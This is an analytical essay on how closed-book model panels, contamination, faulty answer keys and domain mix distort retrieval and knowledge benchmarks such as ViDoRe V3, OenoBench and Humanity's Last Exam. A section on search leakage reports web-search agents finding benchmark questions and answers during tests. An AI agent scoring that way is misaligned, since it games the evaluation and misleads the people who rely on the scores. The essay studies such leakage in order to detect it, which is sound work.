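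Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the Claude, GPT, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2). On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the three averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, Qwen 6.27, and Gemini and DeepSeek about 5.6 each. A statistical test on the model averages found no significant difference between the two groups ($p = 0.30$). Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used both for filtering and in the evaluation, scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect real differences in safety.

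The evidence for that conclusion is weak, as they partly acknowledge. With three outsiders, the test could have missed a substantial bias. Their 95% interval for the difference in averages runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the bias could be almost zero or large. Comparing different models also can't establish whether the filter is biased or one family is safer. The 2021 study avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after filtering.

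### GPT-5.2 against Gemini 3 Pro

Loison and colleagues use the split to compare two newer models that are not on the panel, giving both the same retrieved page images. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on easy queries (78.1% to 74.1%) but slightly lower on hard ones (54.1% to 54.5%). The researchers suggest that rankings may shift when a model's memory is less of an advantage.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are effectively tied on the hard queries. There are about 1,244 of these, so the 0.4-point gap is five queries. If exactly one of the two models were right on a fifth of them, about 250, and each model were equally likely to be the right one, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 16 queries, or 1.3 points. Scores also change when models answer the same queries again. In repeat runs by Loison and colleagues on two collections, the average had a standard deviation of 0.94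 points. The settings also differed, with Gemini 3 Pro run at low thinking effort and GPT-5.2 apparently at medium.

GPT-5.2's four-point lead on easy queries, however, is about three times the gap that chance would typically produce under the same assumption. Its advantage therefore probably shrinks between the easy and the hard queries.

Loison and colleagues may be right that GPT-5.2 remembers more and that memory counts for less on hard queries. But the way they selected the hard queries could also explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tie on them. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all missed every hard query, and GPT-5.2 presumably knows many of the same things as those models. The panel also removed queries that Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer, but those models knew less than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore remember more of the remaining answers than GPT-5.2 does. In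 that case, the tie would hide an advantage for GPT-5.2 in reading the pages.

Anyone with the panel's verdict on each query and the two models' graded answers could test this without running a model. They would drop the three OpenAI models from the panel, relabel the queries and compare GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro again, then do the same without the two Google models. If the gap on hard queries changes when the panel does, the selection is at least partly responsible. GPT-5.2 is also the judge, so it graded its own answers. Any favouritism would probably raise its scores on easy and hard queries alike, so it is not a good explanation for the shrinking lead.

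### Labelling separately for each model

A builder can avoid the choice of panel altogether by labelling each query known or unknown from the evaluated model's own closed-book answer, as *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* does. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such labels to study which retrieved passages help which models. They define the usefulness of a passage $d$ to a model $L$ on a query $q$ as

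$$u(d; L, q) = \text{Acc}(L(q,d)) - \text{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

where the first term is 1 if the model answers correctly with the passage and 0 if not, and the second is the same for the model without any passage. If the model already knows the answer, the second term is 1 and no passage can help.

By this definition, different models need different documents. On Natural Questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 74.6% when given only the retrieved passages useful to it, and 55.0% when given those useful to Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. One reason is that when Llama can answer a question without documents, no passage counts as useful to Llama, so Qwen receives none even if it can't answer without them.

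Labels based on a system's own model are the better choice for someone who runs only that system. They show how well the system does on the queries for which its model needs retrieval, and no other model's knowledge affects the result. They cause problems for a leaderboard because every model gets a different set of hard queries. Zhang and colleagues' results on Natural Questions, where both models received the same 20 retrieved passages for each query, illustrate the problem.

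| Accuracy on Natural Questions | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, all queries | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| With passages, all queries | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| With passages, queries known to the model | 85.4% | 86.2% |
| With passages, queries unknown to the model | 42.6% | 49.3% |

With passages, Qwen and Llama score about the same over all queries. When each model is scored only on its own unknown queries, those it can't answer without documents, Qwen is almost seven points ahead. Qwen may be better at using documents, but these scores can't establish that, because they cover different queries. About 75% of the queries are unknown to Qwen, compared with 64% for Llama, so Qwen's unknown queries include many that Llama can answer from memory. Those are probably about better-known facts, which are easier to find and recognise in the passages.

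Comparing the two models only on queries that neither can answer without documents would put them on the same set, but adding another model to the comparison would change that set and all the earlier scores. Per-model labels also require a closed-book run for every new system, while a fixed panel has to answer each query only once.

Without changing the panel's labels, a benchmark can check how well they fit each evaluated model by reporting that model's closed-book score on the hard queries. *GACC-Bench* does this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the questions its filter kept. If GPT-5.2 answered 3% of ViDoRe V3's hard queries from memory and Gemini 3 Pro answered 8%, the hard set would be a stricter test of retrieval for GPT-5.2.

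## What does a correct answer without documents show?

Suppose a panel model gives a figure for Citigroup's net interest margin in 2024 and the judge accepts it. At least five things could explain the success:

- The model knows enough about the subject to answer, or to work the answer out.
- It read the annual report, or something copied from it, in training.
- It saw the benchmark's own question and answer in training, which is contamination.
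- It guessed, or the wording of the query gave the answer away.
- Its answer was wrong or incomplete, and the judge was too lenient.

Knowledge of the subject, memory of a document, contamination, guessing and lenient judging can each weaken a retrieval benchmark, because they let a system score a point without finding the right page. The first two do no harm in a knowledge test, which measures what models know. The other three spoil both kinds of test, because a model can then score points for knowledge it may not have.

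The panel's label records only that some model succeeded, so $c_i$ is 1 in all five cases. Counting the successful models also does little to distinguish the cases. All six may succeed because they know what Basel III is, because the same clue helps them, or because the reference answer is so vague that the judge accepts almost anything.

Researchers also use the word contamination in different ways. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting it, includes cases where the training data contain the source document but not the question. So does *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Given only the question text, six models answered an average of 11.2% of the questions correctly, with scores from 9.1% for Claude Haiku to 15.2% for GPT-5. The paper attributes about 3 points to chance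 on yes/no and other two-option questions, and the other 8 to contamination, meaning facts the models recalled from public documents.

That breakdown sorts the correct answers by type of question, which is only a rough guide to how the models produced them. A model may answer a yes/no question from memory rather than by guessing, and an apparently recalled fact may come from general knowledge or a good guess.

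Contamination in the narrower sense, memory of the benchmark's own items, can't explain much of the share of easy queries in ViDoRe V3. All six panel models came out in 2025, before the benchmark's publication in January 2026, so they had little chance to train on its queries, though newer models could have. But the six models may well have trained on the documents, which Loison and colleagues chose from openly licensed sources. These include two free textbooks and a collection of books and presentations on drug regulation from 2016 to 2023.

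Retrieval can also make a model fail questions it can answer without documents, sometimes on a large scale. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions for agents that search the web. Without tools, the models on average answered 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search a document library from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The library still held documents that looked relevant but weren't, so an ordinary retriever would probably do less harm.

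### Telling the causes apart

Four checks could help to separate the causes. The table shows whether correct answers of each kind should persist under each check.

| Cause of the correct answer | Reworded queries | Documents newer than the training data | Private queries | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Persist | Persist unless the answer depends on new facts | Persist | Persist |
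| Memory of the document | Persist | Disappear | Persist | Mostly persist |
| Memory of the benchmark item | Often disappear | Disappear | Disappear | Persist |
| Lucky guess | Often disappear | Persist | Persist | Often disappear |
| Clue in the wording | Disappear if the clue does | Persist | Persist | Persist |
| Lenient judge | Persist | Persist | Persist | Mostly persist |

Rewording a test item can expose contamination because a model that has memorised the item may depend on its exact words. *SPENCE* (2026) tests this on benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries. It pairs each question with paraphrases, ranked by how far their sentence structure departs from the original. Accuracy dropped considerably as the structure moved further from the original. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice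 knowledge test, and gave them to six models. With indirect wording, accuracy dropped by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points on both law and ethics.

It is hard to tell how much of such a drop is due to contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question, after checking that the meaning stayed the same. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across all the wordings. Yet on 30% of the questions, the result depended on the wording. The overall score barely changed because some results went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average score across wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its original score. Contamination could explain this, as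 GSM8K has been public since 2021, but so could clumsier wording.

Because of this instability, rewording only the easy queries can falsely suggest contamination. A query is easy because a model answered one particular wording correctly, sometimes by luck, so some of those successes will vanish under a new wording even if no model has ever seen the benchmark. A fair check rewords the hard queries too. For a given model, let $b$ be the number of queries that go from right to wrong and $c$ the number that go from wrong to right. Instability alone should make $b$ and $c$ about equal, while memorised wording should make $b$ larger. Clumsy rewording also makes $b$ larger, so the builder needs to reword some newly written queries in the same way. A bigger drop in accuracy on the published queries than on the new ones would then point to contamination.

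Searching a model's training data for the queries is more direct, but it works only when the developer has published the data. *Excess Separability* points out that it also misses paraphrased copies. Estimates of contamination can vary widely with the method used. In the MMLU study, a text search flagged 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated, while testing whether models could reconstruct the test items flagged 72.5% on average.

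A model can't have memorized a document or a benchmark that is newer than its training data. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction, and it leaves out widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% on them closed-book. This suggests that guessing and lenient judging add very little to closed-book scores, at least when the answer is one short, specific phrase. Most closed-book successes on the older BrowseComp questions must therefore come from something the models had learned, which could have been in the benchmark itself or in ordinary training text.

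The American bank reports in ViDoRe V3 would allow a similar check, because a model whose training data end before 2025 can't have read them. If it still gives Citigroup's full-year margin correctly, it has extrapolated from earlier results or guessed.

Loison and colleagues keep two of their ten collections private, on nuclear energy and telecommunications, with 680 queries between them. Models can't have memorised these unpublished queries, though their training data may include the documents from other sources. The private collections also cover different subjects from the public ones, so a model may score lower on them only because the subjects are harder. Holding back some queries from every collection would give a cleaner comparison. To protect the private collections, Loison and colleagues left them out of the closed-book test, so the share of their queries that would be labelled easy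 is unknown.

Asking a model the same question several times rules out most lucky guesses, because a model that picks at random from four options is right five times out of five only about once in a thousand tries. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same guess every time, for example by always answering "yes". Asking the opposite question would expose that habit.

Faghih and colleagues report both the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording and the share it answers correctly in every wording. The first figure was sometimes about 30 percentage points above accuracy on the original wording. The any-correct rule is similarly lenient, but across models rather than wordings. A correct answer in every wording is much stronger evidence that a model knows the answer than a correct answer in just one.

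A person who reads a sample of the accepted answers can expose a lenient judge, which none of these checks does reliably. Another control is to ask questions about invented facts. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the names and values in Wikipedia excerpts, such as one on the Apollo program, with fictitious ones. It then pairs questions about the real text with questions about the invented one to measure how memory affects reading. A benchmark builder could put such questions about invented facts to a panel of models without the text. No model can know the answers, so every answer the judge accepted would come from a guess, a clue in the question or the judge's own error.

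### Answers that leak through search

Agents with web access can also find a benchmark's answers during the test. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) calls this external leakage and distinguishes it from internal leakage, in which a model absorbs information about the benchmark in training. A closed-book test can detect internal leakage but not external leakage, because the models have no search tool.

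Pang and colleagues gave models BrowseComp questions without retrieval to look for internal leakage. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to its broad knowledge. That is plausible, but memorising some of the answers could have produced the same score.

External leakage is easier to establish, because researchers can read what an agent looked up. Pang and colleagues searched each agent's records for signs that it had looked for the benchmark or visited sites that host it. They then used a language model to check whether the content the agent found closely matched the question. They counted a leak only when both tests were positive, which happened in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs, depending on the agent.

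Blocking the leaking sites reduced the accuracy of Agents-A1, the agent with the most leaks, from 91.6% to 46.5% on the affected questions, and its overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%. Another agent, Apodex-mini, had leaks on 3.3% of runs but lost only 0.1 points overall. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell from 81.0% to 76.2%, so it had seldom needed the leaks to answer correctly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sorted leaks on medical benchmarks into three levels of severity. At the mildest level, the search results only point to sites connected with the benchmark. At the second, they include pages that contain the question or the passage behind it, and at the third, the pages also give the answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter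 of the questions.

The middle level doesn't apply to a retrieval benchmark, where finding the source passage is the task. External leakage in general shouldn't affect ViDoRe V3 as long as systems search only the supplied collection. It becomes a risk if someone tests an agent that can also search the web.

### Models and people on the same wine questions

OenoBench (August 2026), Khudov's wine benchmark, compares a closed-book panel with human reviewers. It has 3,266 four-option questions in four tiers, from entry level to expert. Programs collected the underlying facts from government registries, journals, Wikipedia and other sources, and language models turned most of them into questions.

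Khudov tested the questions closed-book at two stages. During generation, a gate gave each question in the first three tiers to a Claude model without the source fact: Haiku 4.5 for tier 1, Sonnet 4.6 for tier 2 and Opus 4.7 for tier 3. Tier 4 questions skipped the gate. The gate tagged questions that the model answered correctly, and Khudov capped their share at 25% in early pilots and later at 50%. The tag means something different in each tier, since a question Haiku can't answer may be easy for Opus. Khudov later relabelled the difficulty of 1,259 questions and the expert tier grew by about 700, so the final tiers don't match the ones the gate used.

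A later audit gave the questions to a panel of three models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, again without the source facts. It flagged 1,601 of the released questions as solvable closed-book and left 1,665 unflagged. Khudov kept both groups and scored 16 model configurations on them. On average, the configurations scored 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions, with gaps between 26.6 and 39.6 points. Khudov calls the unflagged questions "source-grounded", but the configurations apparently answered those without the sources too, so the gap is between two sets of closed-book scores.

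In a check of 50 questions, the panel labelled about 83% solvable without the source, while human reviewers with wine qualifications solved about 12%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.007. Khudov concludes that language models label far too many questions solvable.

The kappa is weak evidence for this. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With rates of 83% and 12%, $p_e$ is $0.83 \times 0.12 + 0.17 \times 0.88 \approx 0.25$. Even if the models had solved every question that the people solved, $p_o$ could only have been $0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29$, and kappa about 0.05. A kappa near zero was therefore almost inevitable once the two rates were so far apart.

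The rates could differ simply because the models know more wine facts than the reviewers. Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata supplied 65% of the facts, and the models have presumably read both. Khudov's own results also suggest that the models really can answer. The 16 configurations averaged 73% on the whole benchmark, which works out at about 90% on the flagged questions and 57% on the others. If a model guesses one in four of the answers it doesn't know, 73% accuracy means that it knows

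$$\frac{0.73 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.64$$

or 64% of them. The audit flagged only 49% of the questions, so it probably missed many that a typical model can answer.

The 50-question check is also a poor guide to the whole benchmark, because Khudov deliberately included questions that had failed the audit or come close. The human score of 12% is odd too, since guessing should give 25%. The reviewers may have left questions blank, or the 12% may reflect their ratings of which questions need a source. Still, if qualified people can't answer most of these questions, general knowledge of wine probably isn't enough, and the models are more likely to be recalling specific facts from documents.

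Clues in the wording may also have helped. Claude models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by a Claude model than on those written by other models. Khudov suspects that traces of Claude's style remained in the wording. OpenAI's models had no clear advantage on their own questions, and Google's models did worse on theirs.

The 32.6-point gap partly reflects how the questions were flagged, because the three model families that flagged them also supplied nine of the 16 configurations. The other seven configurations are Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models. If this overlap explained the gap, the gap should be much smaller for those seven. Averaging Khudov's results within each tier gives the following gaps, in points.

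| Tier | Flagged questions | Unflagged questions | Gap for the nine related configurations | Gap for the seven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 333 | 561 | 29.4 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 472 | 206 | 26.4 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 116 | 885 | 28.4 | 23.8 |

Tier 1 has only 13 unflagged questions, too few for a comparison. The gap is three to five points smaller for the unrelated models in tiers 3 and 4, but more than five points larger in tier 2. Model family therefore explains little of the gap. The mix of tiers explains a little more, because nearly all the entry-level questions are flagged and most of the expert ones aren't. Within tiers 2 to 4, the average gap for all 16 configurations is between 25 and 32 points.

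So the questions that Claude, GPT and Gemini models can answer are mostly also easier for other companies' models. Facts that appear often in training text would produce this pattern, but so would simpler questions or less convincing wrong options. Comparing questions within a tier doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tiers are a poor measure of difficulty for models. The 16 configurations averaged 78.7% on tier 3 but only 68.8% on tier 2.

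## What does it mean when every panel model fails?

A query can be labelled hard for three different reasons. The answer may be in a document that the models haven't memorized, as with Citigroup's net interest margin, in which case a system that finds the right page will probably succeed. The query may be difficult even with the right page, for example because the answer combines figures from several tables. Or the query may be faulty, because its reference answer is wrong or is only one of several defensible answers.

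Someone building a benchmark to test retrieval mainly wants queries that need a document. Difficult queries are useful too, though they test reading more than searching. Faulty queries harm the benchmark, because a system gets no credit even when it finds the right page and reads it correctly.

Some queries are ambiguous only to a model without the documents. For example, "Did JPMorganChase execute more than half of its planned repurchase program?" doesn't specify a year. Anyone with the 2024 annual report can tell which program the query means, but a panel model has to guess, and it may fail even if it remembers the figures for every year. The missing year isn't a flaw in a document benchmark, because every system under test has the report.

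### How faults build up among the failures

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 queries (3%) have wrong reference answers. If no panel model happens to give any of those wrong answers, all 30 queries come out hard. If the panel fails on 500 queries in total, 30 of those 500 are faulty, or 6%, and the easy half has no faults at all. More generally, let $f$ be the faulty share of the whole benchmark, $h$ the hard share, and $q$ the fraction of faulty queries that come out hard. The faulty share of the hard subset is then

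$$\frac{qf}{h}$$

which grows as the hard subset shrinks. If the panel failed on only 100 queries, the same 30 faults would make up 30% of them. A stronger panel therefore leaves fewer queries that a model can answer from memory, but a larger share of the ones it leaves are faulty.

The panel in ViDoRe V3 failed on 51.4% of queries, so even if the hard subset contained every faulty query, its fault rate would be at most about twice the benchmark's overall rate. Those faults could still lower a model's score noticeably. If 6% of the hard queries were faulty and GPT-5.2 missed all of them, its score of 54.1% on the hard subset would mean it scored about 57.6% on the sound queries.

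Ambiguous queries should build up less among the queries labelled hard than queries with wrong reference answers do. Suppose a query has two defensible answers, the reference gives one of them, and each of six models is equally likely to pick either. If the models choose independently, all six pick the other answer only 1.6% of the time, so the any-correct rule nearly always labels the query easy. Models often make the same choice, which raises that figure, but $q$ should still be well below 1 for ambiguous queries on subjects the models know.

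### Questions that nearly every model misses

Khudov ran 16 model configurations on OenoBench and checked the 97 questions that all of them missed. Fifty-four were defective because the marked answer was wrong, every option was correct, or two options were the same. Khudov removed these, dropped nine more as borderline, and kept the other 34 as legitimately hard.

The 97 questions came from a set of 3,329, so all of these defects came from fewer than 3% of the questions. The 97 had also passed an earlier audit. In one part of that audit, three models read each question with its source fact and voted on the marked answer, which exposed 47 wrong answer keys. Removing the 63 defective and borderline questions raised the average score by about 1.4 points but could not change the ranking, because every configuration had scored zero on them.

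Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, made a similar check on a benchmark about the regions of France. A Gemini model wrote the multiple-choice questions from French documents, and 32 fairly small models with public weights answered them. The share of models that answered correctly set each question's tier:

| Models correct | Tier | Questions before the second review |
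|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | Easy | 808 |
| 40% to 80% | Medium | 1,393 |
| 10% to 40% | Hard | 782 |
| Under 10% | Suspiciously hard | 190 |

Volunteers then researched the answers to the 190 suspicious questions. They rejected 41 (22%), usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. The other 149 went into the Hard tier.

Volunteers had earlier reviewed 1,092 of the original candidate questions and judged 7.2% incorrect. The rate among the suspicious questions is three times as high, which probably understates how concentrated the errors are in that group, because a language model had screened out many poor candidates between the two reviews. However, the reviews used slightly different criteria, as reviewers in the first also flagged questions about other countries or about France as a whole.

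Stronger models can also help check the answer keys in the Hard tier, which has 937 questions in the final version. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 88.8% of the questions correctly without being shown any examples. If it never matched a wrong key, at most 11.2% of the keys are wrong. But an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions and answers, so the newer one may share some of its mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, scored 69.8%, so by the same reasoning up to 30.2% of the keys could be wrong.

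Neither rate applies to ViDoRe V3, which has no answer options. If 16 models guessed blindly among four options, they would all miss only 1% of the time. When all 16 miss an OenoBench question, they have usually favoured wrong options, and one explanation is that an option marked wrong is correct. In ViDoRe V3, six failures are expected for a sound query about a figure in a bank's report.

### Failures and disagreement among people

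Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the model they used as a filter, the more annotators disagreed on the test examples that remained. They measured this on SNLI and MultiNLI, where five annotators had labelled each test example. Agreement was high on the examples removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering.

Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were difficult enough for careless annotators to get wrong, ambiguous, or simply mislabelled. They point out that combining several filter models would not solve this problem, because the problem appeared with all of them. So the variety of models in the ViDoRe V3 panel does not protect against faulty queries.

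Bowman and Dahl distinguish disagreements caused by careless labels or unclear instructions from those where reasonable people read the same text differently. Their example of the second kind is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl also cite a finding that 36% of the short-answer annotations in Natural Questions differ significantly from the majority answer. Ambiguity is therefore common in ordinary questions about documents, even before anyone selects the ones that every model fails.

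### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, selected because leading models of the time failed them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all of them in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models each attempted the question eight times. In-house reviewers then weighed the results and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and in-house experts settled on a final version, which gave 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

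The 1,143 revisions don't amount to 1,143 wrong answers, because they apparently include questions where only the worked solution needed correcting. But the scores before and after the audit give an estimate of how many revisions affected the question or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions with that kind of revision and 9.95 points on the exam as a whole. If its score on the unrevised questions stayed the same, the revised ones must make up

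$$\frac{9.95}{38.04} \approx 0.26$$

or 26% of the exam. Four other models give the same figure, and two more give 24% and 29%. The estimate covers only questions without images. It includes some that needed no more than a correction to their notation, and leaves out any faults among the uncertain questions.

The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because models helped draft the corrections and could have pulled some answers towards what models tend to say. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts to guard against this.

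The faults lowered some models' scores more than others'. On the items whose question or answer was revised, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 before the audit (19.0% to 14.4%) and behind it afterwards (48.9% to 52.5%). On the whole exam, Gemini's lead shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Some of the points models scored before the audit must have come from questions with only minor defects. Others may have come from matching a wrong answer, which a model can do by making the same mistake as the question's author or by having seen the answer key in training.

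Faulty queries can distort small gaps between models on a hard subset. On the hard queries in ViDoRe V3, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by about five queries. If 6% of the hard queries were faulty, there would be about 75 faulty ones. If Gemini had the same 4.6-point advantage on them as it had on the exam's unrevised versions, they would account for three or four queries of its lead.

Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which announced in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In Zhai and colleagues' own audit, 38.2% of the biology and medicine questions that had failed the first stage had wrong answers. The share across all biology and medicine questions would be lower, so the two results are roughly compatible.

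Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, had already offered a bounty to people who reported major errors in a beta version. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the bounty ran until 21 March 2025, and the makers replaced the questions they removed before finalizing the set at 2,500 on 3 April. Both audits came later, so a large number of faults remained after the clean-up.

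### Skills that disappear with the easy queries

Bowman and Dahl also object to selecting on failure for a reason that would hold even if every reference answer were right. They argue that a benchmark should test the full range of skills its task requires. If a builder removes every item a model gets right, the benchmark may no longer test some necessary skills, because that model has already mastered them. A later system could lack one of those skills and still score well.

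This is a serious objection to deleting the easy queries. It is weaker when the builder only labels them, as Loison and colleagues do, because the full benchmark keeps the same coverage. But it still applies to the score on the hard queries alone, because anyone who ranks systems by that score, or tunes a system to raise it, is in effect using a filtered benchmark.

A closed-book panel answers from memory, so the hard subset loses certain subjects more than it loses the mastered skills Bowman and Dahl had in mind. Widely taught ideas, like the components of regulatory capital, should become rarer in it, and figures from particular reports more common. If a system is good at looking up figures but bad at finding and explaining an idea spread over several pages, its score on the hard queries may not show this weakness.

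The hard subset is also poorly suited to detecting harm done by retrieval. Retrieval can lead a model away from a correct answer it remembers only on queries the model can answer without documents, and if the panel resembles that model, nearly all of those queries are labelled easy.

### Reviewing the failures

The natural remedy is to have people review the queries that every model misses. Khudov had 97 of these to check, and Almeida Carneiro and colleagues had 190 that nearly every model missed. The public part of ViDoRe V3 has about 1,244. If finding the page and checking the answer against it took 15 minutes per query, reviewing them all would take about 311 hours. By comparison, Bowman and Dahl put the bare minimum for labelling a simple inference example at 45 seconds.

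The models' answers can shorten the list of references to check. If a strong model reaches the reference answer when given the gold pages, the reference is probably sound and can be checked later. Among the rest, the most suspicious are those where several models agree on an answer that the judge rejects. For example, if four models give the same margin for Citigroup and the reference gives another, someone should open the report, which might state the margin on two accounting bases. There is little reason to suspect the reference if all six panel models answer "I don't know".

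Agreement between models is a reason to check again, but it doesn't show that their answer is right. For Zhai and colleagues, the failure of several strong models can trigger a new review, but they don't accept an answer just because models agree on it. This caution makes sense, since Kim and colleagues found that models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer.

How to handle an ambiguous query depends on why it is ambiguous. If the wording omits a year or accounting basis, a reviewer can add it. If reasonable readings differ, Bowman and Dahl suggest either discarding the item or accepting any answer that trustworthy annotators support, which requires more annotators per item. Even experts can't always decide, and Zhai and colleagues still had no verdict on 28% of Humanity's Last Exam after two rounds of work.

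Reviewing only the failures also biases the result. Every correction removes a failure or turns it into a success, so scores almost always rise. A query whose wrong reference answer matches a common misconception will be labelled easy and never reach a reviewer, and systems will keep getting credit for the wrong answer. In CARTE, the second review left out questions on which at least a tenth of the models had matched the answer key, even if the key was wrong.

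A builder can estimate how common such errors are by also having people check a random sample of the easy queries. If they check 100 and find no errors, the error rate among all the easy queries is probably below 3%.

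## Why do some domains have far more easy queries, and what does that do to scores?

In ViDoRe V3, the panel can answer between 30.0% and 86.5% of queries without documents, depending on the domain. The table lists the share that Loison and colleagues report for each of the eight public collections, along with each collection's documents.

| Domain | Source documents | Queries | Easy share |
|---|---|---|---|
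| Computer science | Two open textbooks on computing, Python and data science | 215 | 86.5% |
| Physics | French lecture slides on modern physics and complexity | 302 | 86.4% |
| Pharmaceuticals | Presentations by the US drug regulator and books on drug regulation, 2016–2023 | 364 | 57.1% |
| Industrial maintenance | US Air Force technical manuals | 283 | 38.9% |
| Human resources | European Commission reports on jobs and social policy | 318 | 36.5% |
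| Energy | French government reports and slides | 308 | 32.5% |
| Finance (English) | 2024 annual reports of six large American financial institutions | 309 | 31.7% |
| Finance (French) | 2023–2024 annual reports of five luxury companies | 320 | 30.0% |

The computer science and physics collections consist of teaching material, and they raise the share of easy queries in the whole benchmark from 38% to 48.6%. Replacing them with more annual reports would make that share much lower, even though the models would know as much as before.

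### Repetition, specificity and recency

Unlike a figure in a bank's annual report, a fact in a computer science textbook appears in many other texts, isn't specific to one document, and is usually years old. Any of these differences could explain why models know it.

Measuring the effect of repetition requires access to the training data, which the companies behind the panel models don't publish. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) instead used nanochat, a family of small language models trained on about 97 million public web documents. For each question in Natural Questions, they searched these documents and kept any of the first 100 results that contained the answer. A language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. They found at least one supporting document for 66.2% of the questions.

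Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the questions with supporting documents, but only 0.8% of those without. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost none of the questions correctly, however often the training text repeated the answers.

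Model size also matters more in some ViDoRe V3 domains than in others. On the computer science textbooks, GPT-5-nano scored 74.4% closed-book, nearly as much as GPT-5 (76.3%). On the American bank reports, GPT-5-nano scored 7.4% and GPT-5 scored 25.2%. We would expect this if small models learn mainly the facts that appear often in training text, and larger models also learn some rarer ones. Alternatively, GPT-5-nano may have answered "I don't know" more often on the bank reports.

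*CLADE* (2026) shows the effect of specificity by testing models on 1,800 facts about drugs, such as which disease a drug treats. The odds that a model with 7 billion parameters got a fact right were 3.7 times as high when the drug's Wikipedia article named the exact disease as when it named only the disease's family. Naming only the family helped no more than leaving the disease out. By the same logic, a model could be trained on a lot of text about bank margins without learning Citigroup's margin for 2024. Repetition may also explain part of the drug result, since other web pages probably mention the diseases that Wikipedia names.

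*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested older models such as GPT-4o on about 197,000 questions, each about an American listed company's revenue in one year between 1980 and 2022. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. When a company's market value was ten times as large, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high for GPT-4o and 3.6 times as high for GPT-4o-mini. People write more about large companies, so this also fits the idea that repetition matters. The six institutions in ViDoRe V3 are among the largest in the country, but the panel failed on 68% of the queries about them.

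Newer facts can be easier than older ones. Llama-3-70B gave the correct revenue for 6.3% of companies in 1995 and 54.2% in 2017, though accuracy for all the models dipped in 2021 and 2022. Shah and colleagues note that detailed company filings have been online only since 1995, so later years have more text to learn from. The dip may have occurred because less text had accumulated about the most recent years, but Shah and colleagues leave its cause open.

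*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models do worse on newer medical guidelines, and that the training cutoff doesn't fully explain the decline. It suggests that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which may be part of the reason.

The American bank reports cover the year to 31 December 2024, and at least four of the six panel models can't have read them. GPT-5's knowledge ends on 30 September 2024 and GPT-5 mini's on 31 May 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* and *GPT-5 mini* documentation. The two Gemini models' knowledge ends in January 2025, before American banks generally file their annual reports in February. The panel still answered about 98 of the 309 queries. Most of those probably have answers that also appear in older texts, as the one about Basel III does.

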